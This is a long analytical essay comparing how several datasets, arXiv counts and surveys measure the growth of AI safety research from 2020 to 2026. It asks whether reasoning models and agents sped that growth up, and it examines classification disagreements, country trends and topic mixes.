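Roytburg and Miller cite *Jailbreak Antidote: Runtime Safety-Utility Balance via Sparse Representation Adjustment in Large Language Models*, an ICLR 2025 paper by Guobin Shen and colleagues. It describes a defence against jailbreaks, which are prompts that get a model to ignore its safeguards. The defence adjusts part of the model's internal state while the model runs.

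The language model that labels papers for the three-conference dataset from their titles and abstracts would almost certainly label this one AI safety. Silva and Oduro's first model would too, because their rules count defending a large language model against attacks as safety. The paper would then pass the centrality test, since safety is its main purpose. Under Roytburg and Miller's rule, it would very likely match a safety keyword and pass the second check. It would count as mixed rather than pure safety if its abstract also contained an ethics keyword, such as a passing reference to fairness.

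The AI Index's rule would also count the paper, but only because the title contains "safety". Neither "jailbreak" nor "alignment" is on Reuel's published list. If Shen and colleagues had written "Refusal-Utility Balance" instead, nothing in the title would match, and the paper would count only if the search also covered the abstract and found a word such as "attacks".

The counting rules differ more sharply on *Rethinking AI Safety*, a FAccT 2025 paper that draws on the history of how communities have tried to make roads and drivers safer. The three-conference dataset doesn't cover FAccT, so it leaves the paper out. The AI Index's search would pick it up as a candidate for security and safety, but Silva and Oduro's models classify it as ethics.

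### What causes the disagreement

The AI Index's count covers a broad set of topics, and its total grew more slowly because some of them barely grew. Transparency and privacy together rose from 606 entries to 653 in two years, while the conferences nearly doubled in size. This slowed the total's growth even though the entries for security and safety more than doubled.

But the breadth of the label can't be the whole explanation. Adding together Silva and Oduro's counts of safety and ethics papers approximates a broad label. Including ethics papers slowed the rise, but the combined share still grew from 5.1 percent in 2020 to 12.4 percent in 2025.

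The keywords probably account for much of the remaining disagreement. The vocabulary of AI research changed quickly after ChatGPT. *Topical Phase Transitions in Artificial Intelligence Research* (Khanbayov and Kurban, 2026) found that five large conferences had fewer than 340 papers a year with "language model" among their keywords up to 2022, then 944 in 2023 and 3,720 in 2025. New safety terms arrived along with the new models. People who check the results of a keyword search can remove wrong hits, but they don't see the papers the search missed.

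Comparing the AI Index with the three-conference dataset is one way to test this. The AI Index should count more papers every year, because it covers the same three conferences plus three more and its security and safety group includes ordinary cybersecurity.

| | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Index, security and safety, six conferences | 276 | 521 | 641 |
| Three-conference dataset, narrow safety | 101 | 370 | 744 |

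By 2025 the broader count included fewer papers than the narrower one. Some of the shortfall arises because the AI Index classifies interpretability under transparency, and machine unlearning (making a trained model forget something) under privacy. But those categories grew by only 47 entries in two years, so they don't contain many of the missing papers.

Narrow safety grew by 643 papers at three conferences between 2023 and 2025, but all of responsible AI grew by only 529 papers at six. If both counts were complete, the rest of responsible AI must have shrunk by more than a hundred papers, yet fairness alone gained 250. Either the keywords miss a growing number of safety papers, or the language models accept a growing number that a human checker would reject. Outdated keywords look like the bigger problem, because it would take a lot of mislabelling to explain a gap this size. Some mislabelling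 is still possible, since authors may have learned to describe ordinary work as safety.

Definitions of safety also vary far more than definitions of ethics. Silva and Oduro looked up 1,882 papers that Roytburg and Miller had labelled as safety, and found that they had classed only 27 percent as safety themselves. They had put another 31 percent under reliability and 32 percent under general machine learning, sometimes because the papers used safety words in a technical sense. They agreed with 81 percent of Roytburg and Miller's ethics labels.

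The two narrow series have similar shares, so the choice of conferences matters much less for narrow counts. It matters more for responsible AI because FAccT and AIES publish about 3 percent of all papers at the AI Index's six conferences but more than a sixth of the responsible AI papers.

### A shared jump in 2024 and a split in 2025

| Count | Growth factor, 2024 | Growth factor, 2025 | Change in share, 2024 | Change in share, 2025 |
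|---|---|---|---|---|
| Three-conference dataset | 3.7 | 2.0 | +2.6 points | +1.9 points |
| Silva and Oduro, safety | 3.6 | 2.2 | +2.5 points | +2.4 points |
| Stanford HAI, security and safety | 1.9 | 1.2 | +1.2 points | −0.4 points |
| Stanford HAI, all responsible AI | 1.3 | 1.2 | −0.7 points | −1.3 points |
| Roytburg and Miller, safety and ethics | 1.6 | incomplete | – | – |

Every count of safety papers shows a jump from 2023 to 2024, however it defines safety, so the jump is very unlikely to be an artifact of one classifier. Even Roytburg and Miller's total, which is about half ethics, grew faster that year than in any other year since 2020. It rose from 510 papers in 2020 to 667 in 2021, 938 in 2022, 1,181 in 2023 and 1,871 in 2024.

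In 2025 the two narrow series keep rising steeply, while the keyword series barely grows. Roytburg and Miller's 2025 figure of 1,275 can't show which trend is right because it leaves out NeurIPS and ICML. The total for the other conferences was flat in 2025 if those two supplied 596 of the 2024 papers, and grew if they supplied more.

The narrow series deserve more weight here because a fixed list of keywords is least reliable when the vocabulary is changing. These series differ slightly for 2025, and the difference contains the best hint of a spurt in any of these figures. If both teams labelled papers identically, subtracting the three-conference dataset from Silva and Oduro's totals gives a safety share at their seven other conferences of 1.4 percent in 2023, 3.7 percent in 2024 and 6.9 percent in 2025. The annual gain would then have risen from 2.3 percentage points to 3.1.

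This result is fragile, though. The two teams used different prompts, so they certainly labeled some papers differently. If Silva and Oduro's models found just 8 percent more safety papers than the dataset's model did at the three shared conferences in 2025, the acceleration would disappear. A breakdown of their count by year and conference would show whether the acceleration is real.

### The reversal between the United States and China

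Stanford HAI also sorted responsible AI papers by country. The United States fell from 788 papers in 2024 to 394 in 2025, while China rose from 322 to 812. The figures cover all of responsible AI and don't separate universities from companies. A paper with authors in several countries evidently counts for each of them, since the counts for the ten leading places in 2025 add up to 1,811, more than the year's total of 1,521 papers.

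If these numbers are right, American output halved in a year when the six conferences accepted 36 percent more papers. Stanford HAI called the reversal sharp but consistent with China's lead in AI publications overall. That lead may explain why China is ahead here, but it doesn't explain the fall in American output.

Stanford HAI revised its country figures between editions. In the 2025 edition, Reuel gave the 2024 figures as 669 for the United States and 268 for China. The 2026 edition has 788 and 322 for the same year, although the total is still 1,278 papers. Either the method of assigning papers to countries changed, or the data on where authors work improved.

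This revision can't explain the reversal by itself, because it raised the American figure by 18 percent and the Chinese figure by 20 percent. A change of method could explain it only if the team also treated the 2025 papers differently from the revised 2024 ones, for example by taking authors' affiliations from a source that omits many American institutions. The figure 394 is exactly half of 788, which is a little suspicious but may be a coincidence.

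Some of the shift towards Asia is probably real. Singapore's count rose from 39 to 112 and Hong Kong's from 46 to 98. Both would still have grown by well over half even if their 2024 figures needed the same upward revision as China's. A collapse in American research is much harder to believe. Until someone recounts both years by the same method, the figures are poor evidence that American researchers are leaving the subject.

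## Preprints and the wider research literature

Any response to reasoning models should appear first in preprints, which don't have to wait for conference schedules. arXiv's moderators check that a paper belongs there, and it usually goes online within days. arXiv also records the date of each submission, so a count of safety preprints could in principle show a change in trend within months of o1-preview's release.

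A paper's arXiv number contains the month in which arXiv announced the paper, as arXiv's help page *Availability of submissions* explains. Moderation can delay the announcement until a month after the one in which the paper was submitted, so a monthly series should use submission dates.

### The best available count

Nobody seems to have published sound monthly or quarterly counts of safety preprints. The website for the three-conference dataset has a trend line for arXiv, but it is labelled experimental, and extending the analysis to preprints is listed as future work. The best substitute is the annual figures in *A genealogy of AI safety*, a data-based history of the field on the forum LessWrong.

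Its author first searched arXiv separately for 23 research directions, so some papers were counted several times. The author then ran one combined search of titles and abstracts for safety phrases, which counted each paper once. The post links to its searches but gives the exact terms for only some of the 23 directions. For interpretability, they are "mechanistic interpretability", "sparse autoencoders" and "probing". Dropping the bare word "interpretability" cut the count severalfold because it had matched so many ordinary machine learning papers.

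The table below compares the combined count with the number of preprints in arXiv's AI category, cs.AI, to allow for arXiv's growth. The cs.AI figures cover 2021 to 2025 and come from *Structural shifts in institutional participation and collaboration* (Maganur and Kejriwal, 2026).

| Year | AI preprints | Safety preprints | Safety per 100 AI preprints | Growth factor | Change per 100 | Papers added |
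|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2021 | 12,520 | 351 | 2.8 | – | – | – |
| 2022 | 14,805 | 427 | 2.9 | 1.2 | +0.1 | +76 |
| 2023 | 21,847 | 890 | 4.1 | 2.1 | +1.2 | +463 |
| 2024 | 33,061 | 2,191 | 6.6 | 2.5 | +2.6 | +1,301 |
| 2025 | 44,832 | 3,813 | 8.5 | 1.7 | +1.9 | +1,622 |

The fourth column is a ratio and not a true share, because some safety preprints probably appear only under machine learning, language or security.

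In 2023, the year after ChatGPT's release, the growth factor rose from 1.2 to 2.1, and the yearly gain in the ratio rose from 0.1 to 1.2. In 2025, the first full year after o1-preview, the growth factor fell from 2.5 to 1.7, and the gain fell from 2.6 to 1.9. Only the raw count rose by more than it had the year before. Authors also had more time to respond to o1-preview, which came out almost four months before the start of 2025, than to ChatGPT, which came out one month before the start of 2023. A response as strong as the one to ChatGPT should therefore be easy to see in 2025, but there is no sign of one.

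Preprints reacted to ChatGPT sooner than conferences. Almost a third of the preprint ratio's total rise between 2022 and 2024 had happened by 2023, compared with less than a fifth of the rise in the safety share at the three conferences.

The counts are too imprecise to rule out a weaker response to reasoning models. About 300 more safety preprints in 2025, or 8 percent, would have made that year's gain equal to the gain in 2024, and a keyword search can easily miss that many. The search terms also probably favour recent papers, because they reflect current vocabulary. The term "agent foundations", for instance, barely appears on arXiv before 2024, although the research it describes is much older. This bias would exaggerate recent growth, so it is unlikely to have caused the slowdown.

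Yearly totals also can't show when the growth rate changed. A steady 318 safety preprints a month in 2025 would have produced the same total as 220 a month in the first half and about 415 a month in the second, which would look a lot like a sudden increase.

Growth in interpretability research did speed up. Preprints matching its search terms rose from 125 in 2023 to 257 in 2024 and 657 in 2025, a 2.1-fold increase followed by a 2.6-fold one. Reasoning models may have contributed, but so may Gemma Scope, a large open set of sparse autoencoders that Google DeepMind released in July 2024, two months before o1-preview. Sparse autoencoders break up a model's internal activity into parts that people can interpret more easily, and the release spared other researchers the work of training their own.

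The total number of safety preprints is also uncertain. The yearly figures add up to 7,672 for 2021 to 2025, while *I had Claude read every AI safety paper since 2020* describes a database of close to 4,000 papers. Its author started with about 350 known papers, gathered some 8,000 that cited at least three of them, and kept those that the language model Claude confidently classified as safety. The result depends on the starting papers, and the author warns that it underrepresents 2020 and 2021, so it can't be used to check the trend.

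### Growth across the AI categories

Monthly data exist for whole arXiv categories. Contaldi (2026), a physicist at Imperial College London, fitted a steady growth rate to each category, adjusting for seasons and the number of weekdays in each month, then looked for the point where a change in the rate would most improve the fit. A change counted only if the improvement outweighed a penalty for the model's added complexity.

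| Category | Yearly growth, January 2022 to November 2025 | January–September 2025 against 2024 | January–September 2026 against 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI (cs.AI) | 47% | 41% | 43% |
| Machine learning (cs.LG) | 18% | 20% | 25% |
| Language (cs.CL) | 44% | 21% | 19% |
| All computer science | 24% | 24% | 33% |
| Everything outside computer science | 8% | 10% | 28% |

The best-fitting break falls outside the period from September 2024 to November 2025 in all three AI-related categories. For cs.AI, it is in February 2024, but it barely improves the fit. The language category has a clearer break at about the same time, when its growth slowed. Machine learning has one between December 2025 and June 2026. The search allowed only one break per category, so it could have missed a weaker second one.

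These totals cover all AI research, so they can't show what happened to safety research within it. They do rule out the possibility that the safety ratio rose less in 2025 because a sudden increase in other AI papers after o1-preview masked a jump in safety papers.

Choosing what to divide by is hard because authors can list a paper in several categories. In September 2026 arXiv had 6,008 papers under AI (cs.AI), 5,730 under machine learning and 2,880 under language. The total, 14,618, is equal to three quarters of the number of computer science papers that month, but it counts many papers two or three times, since a paper on training a language model might appear in all three categories. Using cs.AI alone avoids this, but its very fast growth may partly come from authors adding the AI label to papers they would once have listed only elsewhere, in which case the ratio understates safety's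 rise.

Computer science as a whole is a safer denominator. arXiv's *Article statistics for 2025* list 136,823 computer science articles, plus 15,395 that authors filed under other fields and cross-listed to computer science. Safety preprints were 2.5 percent of the total. If computer science grew by 24 percent in each of the two years before, as Contaldi's trend implies, the safety share was about 0.9 percent in 2023 and 1.8 percent in 2024. The share gained 0.9 percentage points in 2024 and 0.7 in 2025, so growth slows on this measure as well.

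### Papers that are easier to write

Agents can increase the number of safety preprints by giving researchers something new to study and by helping them produce papers faster. The spurt hypothesis is about the first effect, but a count of preprints includes papers that result from both.

The second effect, chatbots helping scientists write more papers, seems to have been small until late 2025. Outside computer science, submissions grew by about 8 percent a year from 2022 to November 2025, close to arXiv's long-term rate. If chatbots had allowed scientists to write many more papers, submissions in physics and mathematics should have grown faster too. This argument is weaker for computer scientists, because their use of language models for writing spread faster than mathematicians' did. Contaldi also cites a study by Kusumegi and colleagues in which scientists who adopted these models posted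 between 24 and 89 percent more preprints. Critics replied that the method finds an increase even when the adoption dates are fake. Dividing the number of safety preprints by the number of all AI or computer science preprints cancels the effect, unless safety researchers rely on such help more than their colleagues do.

From December 2025 to September 2026, submissions outside computer science ran 17 percent above their trend. Mathematics papers without a computer science listing rose from 3,945 in September 2025 to 8,203 a year later. About two thirds of that growth came from an increase in the number of authors, and single-author papers became much more common. Contaldi attributes these changes to models, released in late 2025, that can carry out long tasks by themselves. For Contaldi's own paper, Claude Opus 5.5 retrieved the data, ran the analysis and wrote the first draft in under four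 hours. Contaldi thinks this work would normally have taken at least a week.

The cs.AI category shows no sign of a similar surge, since it was 5 percent below its own trend over the same months. But that trend was already growth of 47 percent a year, and nobody knows how much of the growth now depends on agents. A jump in safety preprints in 2026 would therefore be weaker evidence of new interest than the same jump in 2024.

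### New rules at arXiv

On 31 October 2025, arXiv announced in a notice titled *Attention Authors* that its computer science section would take review articles and position papers only after a journal or conference had peer-reviewed and accepted them. Language models had made papers without new results "fast and easy to write", arXiv said in a statement quoted by 404 Media. According to The Decoder, arXiv presented the change as stricter enforcement of an old rule and exempted ordinary research papers.

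arXiv's requirement that position papers show proof of peer review, in place by November 2025, may affect AI safety more than most subjects, because the field's literature regularly includes arguments about what AI developers should do. For example, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic and the UK AI Security Institute backed "Chain of Thought Monitorability", a July 2025 position paper on preserving the ability to read a model's reasoning. The paper would have needed this proof if it had been submitted four months later.

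The rule can't explain the slower growth in 2025, because it applied only in the last two months. Computer science submissions fell by 17 percent from October to November, from 13,732 to 11,386, but November had 20 weekdays and October had 23, so the fall per weekday was only about 5 percent. Even if one safety preprint in ten was a review or position paper and all of these disappeared in November and December, the 2025 total would be only about 65 papers too low. Matching the gain in 2024 would have taken about 300 more.

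In 2026 the rule applies all year, and arXiv has added others:

- From 21 January it stopped accepting institutional email addresses under its endorsement policy, which governs who may submit, according to its *latest news* page.
- By July, authors who submitted unchecked output from a language model risked a year's suspension, as CERN Courier (2026) reported. Invented references are one sign of such output.
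- Since 1 October nobody has been able to submit more than two new papers a month. Contaldi found no visible fall in submissions during the first three weeks.

Even a complete figure for 2026 will be hard to compare with the one for 2025, because these rules lower the count and agents raise it.

### The universities' part

Maganur and Kejriwal studied who was behind the growth in AI preprints after ChatGPT. The total in cs.AI rose by 18 percent in 2022, then by 48 percent in 2023, 51 percent in 2024 and 36 percent in 2025. They describe this as a surge following ChatGPT's release, and the timing fits their data. Contaldi's best model for all of arXiv puts the first upturn in mid-2022, a few months before ChatGPT's release, but it can't distinguish this upturn from the recovery after the pandemic.

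The language model GPT-4o-mini sorted the papers by their authors' employers. Its labels matched a human check on 93 of 100 papers. The academic group also includes government laboratories.

| Authors | 2022 | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Academic only | 6,358 | 9,784 | 15,027 | 18,335 |
| Academic and industry | 3,186 | 4,623 | 6,412 | 7,441 |
| Industry only | 822 | 1,219 | 1,902 | 2,594 |
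| Unknown | 4,438 | 6,221 | 9,720 | 16,462 |

On these numbers, purely academic output grew by 22 percent in 2025, after growing by 54 percent in each of the two previous years. Much of this slowdown comes from missing information, because the unknown group grew by 69 percent. To correct for this, Maganur and Kejriwal looked up 50 unknown papers from each year by hand. Of the 2025 papers they checked, 62 percent were purely academic. Applying the results to all unknown papers gives academic growth of 56 percent in 2023, 44 percent in 2024 and 33 percent in 2025.

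After this correction, purely academic papers made up about 65 percent of the total in 2022, 68 percent in 2023 and 64 percent in 2025. Only 50 papers were checked per year, so the 2025 figure could be off by about five points either way, and the academic share may not have changed. Including papers with both academic and non-academic authors, academics contributed to roughly nine in ten AI preprints in 2025.

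Universities kept pace with the surge, despite worries that only companies could afford to work on large models. Joint papers were rarer than they would be if authors teamed up at random, since people mostly write with their own colleagues. Maganur and Kejriwal did not separate out safety papers. Universities may have a smaller share of safety research than of AI research as a whole, since companies and nonprofits founded much of the field, but their share would have to be much smaller for academics to be a minority.

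### The broad literature up to 2024

ETO covers much more than arXiv. Using its broad definition of safety, it trained a machine learning model to find safety articles in a collection of hundreds of millions of scholarly works. ETO includes only articles with English titles and abstracts, and warns that the model produces some false positives.

ETO found about 45,000 safety articles from 2018 to 2023. Output rose by 312 percent over that period, close to the 315 percent that the previous edition reported for 2017 to 2022. If ETO had not revised its data between editions, these figures would imply that safety articles grew by about the same factor in 2023 as in 2018. The jump that ETO reported for 2023 would then be large mainly in absolute terms. Safety's steady share of about 2 percent also depends heavily on which literature it is measured against. *Brainrot* (2026) used a broad count at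 leading peer-reviewed AI venues and put safety's share at about 9 percent in 2022 and 12 percent in 2025.

ETO's *Announcing Updates to the Research Almanac* moved the period covered forward to 2019–2024. ETO now lists 11,829 safety articles with American authors and 6,772 with Chinese authors. Between 2019 and 2024, annual output rose 66 percent for the United States, or about 11 percent a year, and 365 percent for China, or about 36 percent a year. ETO's data end before the year in which Stanford HAI's count of American responsible AI papers halved. Of the ten most productive organisations, eight were universities or public research bodies and two were companies. Carnegie Mellon came first with 646 articles, followed by Tsinghua University with 588.

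The two editions can't be compared to find out what happened in 2024, because their numbers are inconsistent. Americans contributed to 30 percent of the 45,000 articles in the older edition, or about 13,500. The newer edition drops 2018, adds 2024 and has about 1,700 fewer articles with American contributors. If the data for the other years were unchanged, American output would have been lower in 2024 than in 2018, which is very hard to reconcile with growth of 66 percent since 2019. The likely reason for the inconsistency is that ETO has improved its records of where authors work and revised how it classifies research fields.

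A clean yearly series from ETO would still end too early to test the spurt hypothesis. When o1-preview came out, 110 days of 2024 remained, enough for a quick preprint but rarely for a journal article. DeepSeek-R1, Claude Code and Codex did not appear until 2025. Even if researchers had published twice as many safety articles as usual in December 2024, the year's total would have risen by only about 8 percent.

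## Whether the new papers are about reasoning models and agents

If reasoning models and agents drove the recent growth in safety research, more and more of the added papers should be about them. Researchers might, for example, search a model's written reasoning for signs of deception, or test whether a web page can trick an agent into leaking a password. A rise in such papers isn't enough to show that growth sped up, though, because the same researchers might otherwise have written about chatbots. The rest of safety research must also have kept growing at about its old pace.

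Conference papers from 2026 are the best place to look, since most authors at the 2025 conferences had little time to respond to o1-preview.

### The main topics

Both teams that counted narrow safety papers gave each paper one main topic.

| Topic | Three conferences, 2019–2026 | Ten conferences, 2020–2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Interpretability | 657 | 761 |
| Alignment training | 457 | 398 |
| Adversarial robustness | 298 | 127 |
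| Red-teaming | 286 | 422 |
| Safeguards | 199 | 124 |
| Scalable oversight | 164 | 113 |
| Dangerous-capability tests | 55 | 11 |
| Monitoring | 53 | 18 |
| Multi-agent safety | 45 | 19 |
| Scheming and deception | 34 | 14 |
| Control | 9 | 2 |
| Everything else | 71 | 173 |

Alignment training teaches a model to behave as its developers intend. Scalable oversight is the study of how to supervise systems whose work people can't easily check. Control research is about how developers could safely use a model even if it may be working against them.

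Interpretability, red-teaming and alignment training make up 72 percent of the papers that Silva and Oduro counted at ten conferences. The same topics, together with adversarial robustness, make up 73 percent of the papers in the three-conference dataset.

The four topics most closely tied to reasoning models and agents (monitoring, multi-agent safety, scheming and control) together have 141 papers in the three-conference dataset, or 6 percent. Even if all 141 had appeared in 2026, they would have added only 1.2 percentage points to safety's share of accepted papers, which rose by 4.2 points between 2024 and 2026. These topics therefore can't explain most of the rise.

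But these topics are kinds of research, so they don't show which systems the researchers studied. A paper on hiding malicious instructions in an agent's inbox would probably count as red-teaming, and one on the inner workings of DeepSeek-R1 as interpretability. Research on agents and reasoning models could therefore be spread across the large topics.

### How the mix changed

Silva and Oduro found that interpretability and related work fell from 56 percent of safety papers in 2020 to 33 percent in 2025. Over the same period, research on attacking, testing and constraining models rose from 18 to 60 percent. Agent foundations, the mathematical theory of idealised agents, fell from 18 percent to less than 1 percent.

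The 2020 percentages come from only 34 papers, so they are unstable. Interpretability grew from 19 papers to about 417, and its share fell only because attacks and defences grew faster, from about 6 to about 770. Silva and Oduro attribute the growth in attacks and defences to the spread of chat models, which gave researchers systems to attack and a reason to build safeguards.

In the three-conference dataset, adversarial robustness was the leading topic until interpretability overtook it in 2023. This differs from Silva and Oduro's findings for the early years, probably because they classify attacks on image classifiers under reliability. Work on dangerous-capability tests, scheming and monitoring later grew from almost nothing, but interpretability had already taken the lead before reasoning models existed.

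### Estimating the number of papers on agents

Nobody seems to have counted the safety papers on agents or reasoning models directly. A simple way to count them would be to search the titles and abstracts of safety papers from 2025 and 2026 for "agent", "tool use", "reasoning model", "chain of thought" and "reasoning trace", then read the matches and remove the false ones.

A count of papers about agents would include many that aren't about language-model agents. PIRA Blog's *What ICLR 2026 Is Really About* (2026), a personal post that sorted 5,410 ICLR posters into overlapping categories, found 1,533 with an agent theme, but only 750 of the posters on language models involved agents or tool use. Many of the other agent posters are probably about agents in an older sense, such as a program that learns a game by trial and error.

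Benchmarks, the standard tests for comparing models, offer a rough substitute for a direct count. *What Do We Expect from LLMs?* (2026) classified papers that proposed benchmarks for language models, including those unrelated to safety. The table covers January to August of each year.

| | 2024 | 2025 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Benchmark papers | 1,683 | 3,284 | 5,734 |
| On agents or tool use | 152 | 428 | 1,624 |
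| Share on agents or tool use | 9.0% | 13.0% | 28.3% |

Agents accounted for 17 percent of the increase in benchmark papers in 2025 and 49 percent in 2026. Benchmark papers on other systems also kept growing, by 1,325 in 2025 and 1,254 in 2026, so in this literature agents added to the existing growth.

We can estimate the share of safety papers about agents by assuming that safety researchers turned to agents at the same pace. The deadlines for the 2025 conferences fell, on average, between the first two benchmark periods, so the midpoint of those periods' shares, 11 percent, is a reasonable guess for 2025. The same method gives 20.7 percent for 2026. For 2024, 9 percent is probably a little too high, because that year's papers came before most of the first benchmark period.

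| Year | Safety papers | Estimated number on agents | Gain in safety share from agent papers | Gain from all other safety papers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2024 | 370 | 33 | – | – |
| 2025 | 744 | 82 | +0.3 points | +1.6 points |
| 2026 (no NeurIPS) | 999 | 206 | +1.1 points | +1.2 points |

On these numbers, papers about agents accounted for almost half of the gain in 2026, while the rest of safety research gained less than the year before. The true number of agent papers in 2026 could easily be anywhere from 130, using the 2025 benchmark share unchanged, to 283, using the 2026 share. Agents would account for 0.4 of the 2.3-point gain at the low end and 1.7 at the high end, which would leave 0.6 for the rest of safety research.

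Whatever the exact number is, safety's total share grew by about two percentage points in each year, so the more of the 2026 gain came from agents, the less came from other safety research. If agents became a big subject, their growth mostly replaced growth elsewhere in the field. But these figures can't rule out that growth would have faded without agents.

The assumption that safety papers resemble benchmark papers is also doubtful. Interpretability researchers can do a lot without agents, which would make the estimate too high, but security researchers have an unusually strong reason to study agents, because an attack on an agent can lead to real actions. PIRA Blog reported that agent papers at ICLR 2026 seemed increasingly to resemble security research, with many on prompt injection and the misuse of tools. By its count, a third of the language-model posters involved agents, somewhat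 above the benchmark share. However, its categories are broad, and it put 17.6 percent of all posters under safety and alignment, about twice the share in the three-conference dataset.

The work on agents includes policy arguments and reviews of known attacks. At ICML 2026, ELLIS Institute Tübingen (2026) presented a position paper by Ivaxi Sheth, Jan Wehner and colleagues. Its position, according to the title, is that safety must come before the deployment of open-ended agents. *A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents* (2026) reviewed 116 papers from January 2021 to April 2026. It included papers on attacks, defences and evaluation methods, but excluded papers on language-model safety that didn't involve agents.

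A yearly count of those 116 papers would be a poor measure of growth, because it would partly reflect a change in the survey's entry rules. The survey generally required preprints from before 2025 to have at least 20 citations. Later preprints had had little time to collect citations, so it accepted them without that minimum if they filled a gap in the review. Twenty-six papers got in this way.

### Research on reasoning traces

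The effect of reasoning models is easier to see in chain-of-thought monitoring, where an automated system reads a model's written reasoning and flags possible misbehaviour. In a history of the subject, Stanford AI Lab found that the term first appeared on arXiv in March 2025, in a paper by Baker and colleagues. About 30 papers followed within a year.

The idea dates back to at least November 2023, when Naihin and colleagues described a monitor for AutoGPT, an early agent built on a language model. The monitor read the agent's actions and the "thoughts" the agent wrote before acting. Reading the thoughts made the monitor better at catching unsafe behaviour, including unsafe code.

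A gap of about sixteen months followed. Stanford AI Lab suggests that researchers had to wait for models like o1. Just after o1's announcement, Sprague and colleagues reported that writing out intermediate steps did little for earlier models outside mathematics, logic and coding. If a model could do most harmful things without reasoning in writing, there was less to gain from reading what it wrote. Reasoning models changed that, although the lab says it can't tell from the published record whether this is why research on the subject then grew quickly.

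This is good evidence that reasoning models created work for safety researchers, but the amount was small. Thirty papers would be less than 1 percent of the 3,813 safety preprints that *A genealogy of AI safety* counted in 2025. The total for reasoning models must be larger, because the search term misses related research, such as attacks on these models and studies of whether their written steps reflect how they reach an answer. But doubling the 1.9-point gain in safety's conference share in 2025 would have taken more than 230 extra papers.

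Some new subjects also arose independently of reasoning models. Shallow Review of Technical AI Safety's *Black-box safety (understand and control current model behaviour)*, part of a yearly catalogue of research, lists 17 papers for 2025 on chain-of-thought monitoring and 17 on emergent misalignment, the discovery that training a language model to do one narrow bad thing can make it behave badly in general. That effect can occur without a long chain of reasoning or an agent.

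### Did researchers relabel older work?

Silva and Oduro rejected most of the papers that Roytburg and Miller had called safety, so there is plenty of ordinary machine learning that authors could present as safety research. Agreement between the two teams was 97 percent at the ethics conference FAccT but only 37 percent at NeurIPS, so the boundary between safety and other machine learning is least clear where most safety papers appear.

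The centrality test in Silva and Oduro's study gives some idea of how much relabelling took place. About a quarter of the candidate papers passed the test in 2020, compared with about four fifths in 2025. Candidates that passed rose from 0.5 to 6.4 percent of all papers, while those that failed stayed at roughly 1.5 to 2 percent. If researchers had merely added a sentence about safety to ordinary abstracts, more of the candidates should have failed over time.

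This is fairly strong evidence against superficial relabelling. It doesn't rule out more thorough relabelling, because the language model judged only titles and abstracts. An author could still pass by rewriting the whole abstract around safety and leaving the experiments unchanged.

Many papers didn't need safety language to be counted. Silva and Oduro found that 37 percent of the safety papers described no harm. General research on a model's inner workings counts even if its authors never present it as a way to prevent harm. Growth in such papers may reflect the popularity of interpretability more than interest in safety, but it isn't the result of authors adopting a safety label.

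Some work that began as safety research has also lost that label. Reinforcement learning from human feedback, which trains a model using people's judgements of its answers, began as a safety method and became a standard part of making chatbots. *A genealogy of AI safety* counted 25 preprints on this and related methods in 2021, 1,010 in 2024 and 1,777 in 2025. Researchers no longer regard most of this work as safety, and the count of safety papers would be much higher if they still included all of it. PIRA Blog found 503 language-model posters on alignment and related training methods at ICLR 2026, more than the 457 alignment-training papers in the three-conference dataset across all years.

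In 2025 the British government renamed its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute, and the American government renamed its counterpart the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. The word "safety" was therefore not becoming more fashionable everywhere. This is only weak evidence against the idea that academics relabelled existing work as safety, because they don't have to copy governments.

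### Or did they keep their topics and change the models?

A more convincing explanation is that researchers kept working on familiar topics but tested newer models. Khanbayov and Kurban found five papers on large language models at the language conference ACL in 2022 and 447 in 2025. Machine translation, which had peaked at 64 papers there in 2019, stayed roughly flat after 2022. With a change this large in the surrounding field, safety researchers would have found language models hard to avoid.

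Xue, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-Dimensional Knowledge Profiling with Large-Scale Literature Database and Hierarchical Retrieval*, analysed more than 100,000 papers from 22 conferences. They grouped papers with similar titles and abstracts into over 300 topics, without choosing the topics beforehand. Reasoning and preference alignment each passed 200 papers a year by 2025, and safety and robustness grew fastest. The 2025 data are incomplete, covering 18,145 papers compared with 25,538 in 2024, but they show that reasoning was becoming popular well beyond safety research.

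The number of safety papers can rise when researchers test a different kind of model, even if their research question stays the same. Silva and Oduro classed attacks on image classifiers as reliability research and attacks on chatbots as safety research, so a group that switched from classifiers to chatbots added to their safety count. A later switch from chatbots to agents would not raise the count, because the group's work was already classed as safety.

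This would explain why there was no jump as large as the one in 2024 after reasoning models appeared. ChatGPT brought existing research groups into AI safety, and the later models mostly gave them something new to test. This is still a hypothesis, because nobody has tracked individual groups through these changes. One could test it by counting how many researchers who published safety papers on agents in 2026 had earlier published safety papers on chatbots.

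Academics may also be slow to switch to newer models. *I had Claude read every AI safety paper since 2020* complains that academic papers often treat models more than a year old as the state of the art. If this is common, many papers from 2025 were still about the chatbots of 2023 and 2024. Researchers have good reasons to use older models, since they can study small open ones cheaply and in detail. But results on a chatbot may not apply to an agent that can run programs and send messages.

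### The complaint that safety research is too narrow

More papers don't necessarily mean researchers are studying the most important risks. Silva and Oduro compared the kinds of evidence used in safety and ethics papers, and argue that safety research focuses too much on models and too little on people.

| Kind of evidence or method | Safety papers | Ethics papers |
|---|---|---|
| Automated metrics | 93.8% | 68.5% |
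| Analysis of a model's internals | 37.6% | 2.2% |
| Attacks | 21.4% | 3.5% |
| Data from participants | 1.1% | 9.8% |
| Systems in actual use | 0.8% | 4.8% |
| Audits | 0.4% | 4.9% |

Eleven percent of safety papers mentioned harm to people or social groups, compared with 78 percent of ethics papers. Among safety topics, the share was 2 percent in interpretability, 22 percent in red-teaming and 46 percent in auditing. The overall share barely changed as the field grew, from 10.6 percent in 2020–2022 to 11.3 percent in 2023–2025.

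Silva and Oduro trace this narrowness to a choice about which harms count. Most AI companies' safety frameworks set thresholds for weapons, cyberattacks and loss of control, but not for racial discrimination. These frameworks influence which tests researchers build and, in turn, which research gets funding. Silva and Oduro draw on the Black studies scholar Sylvia Wynter, who argues that modern Western thought treats the white, middle-class man as if he represented all of humanity. They think this is why serious harm to Black people is classed as bias rather than as catastrophe, a term kept for threats to everyone. None of the 2,182 safety papers mentioned Black communities in its abstract.

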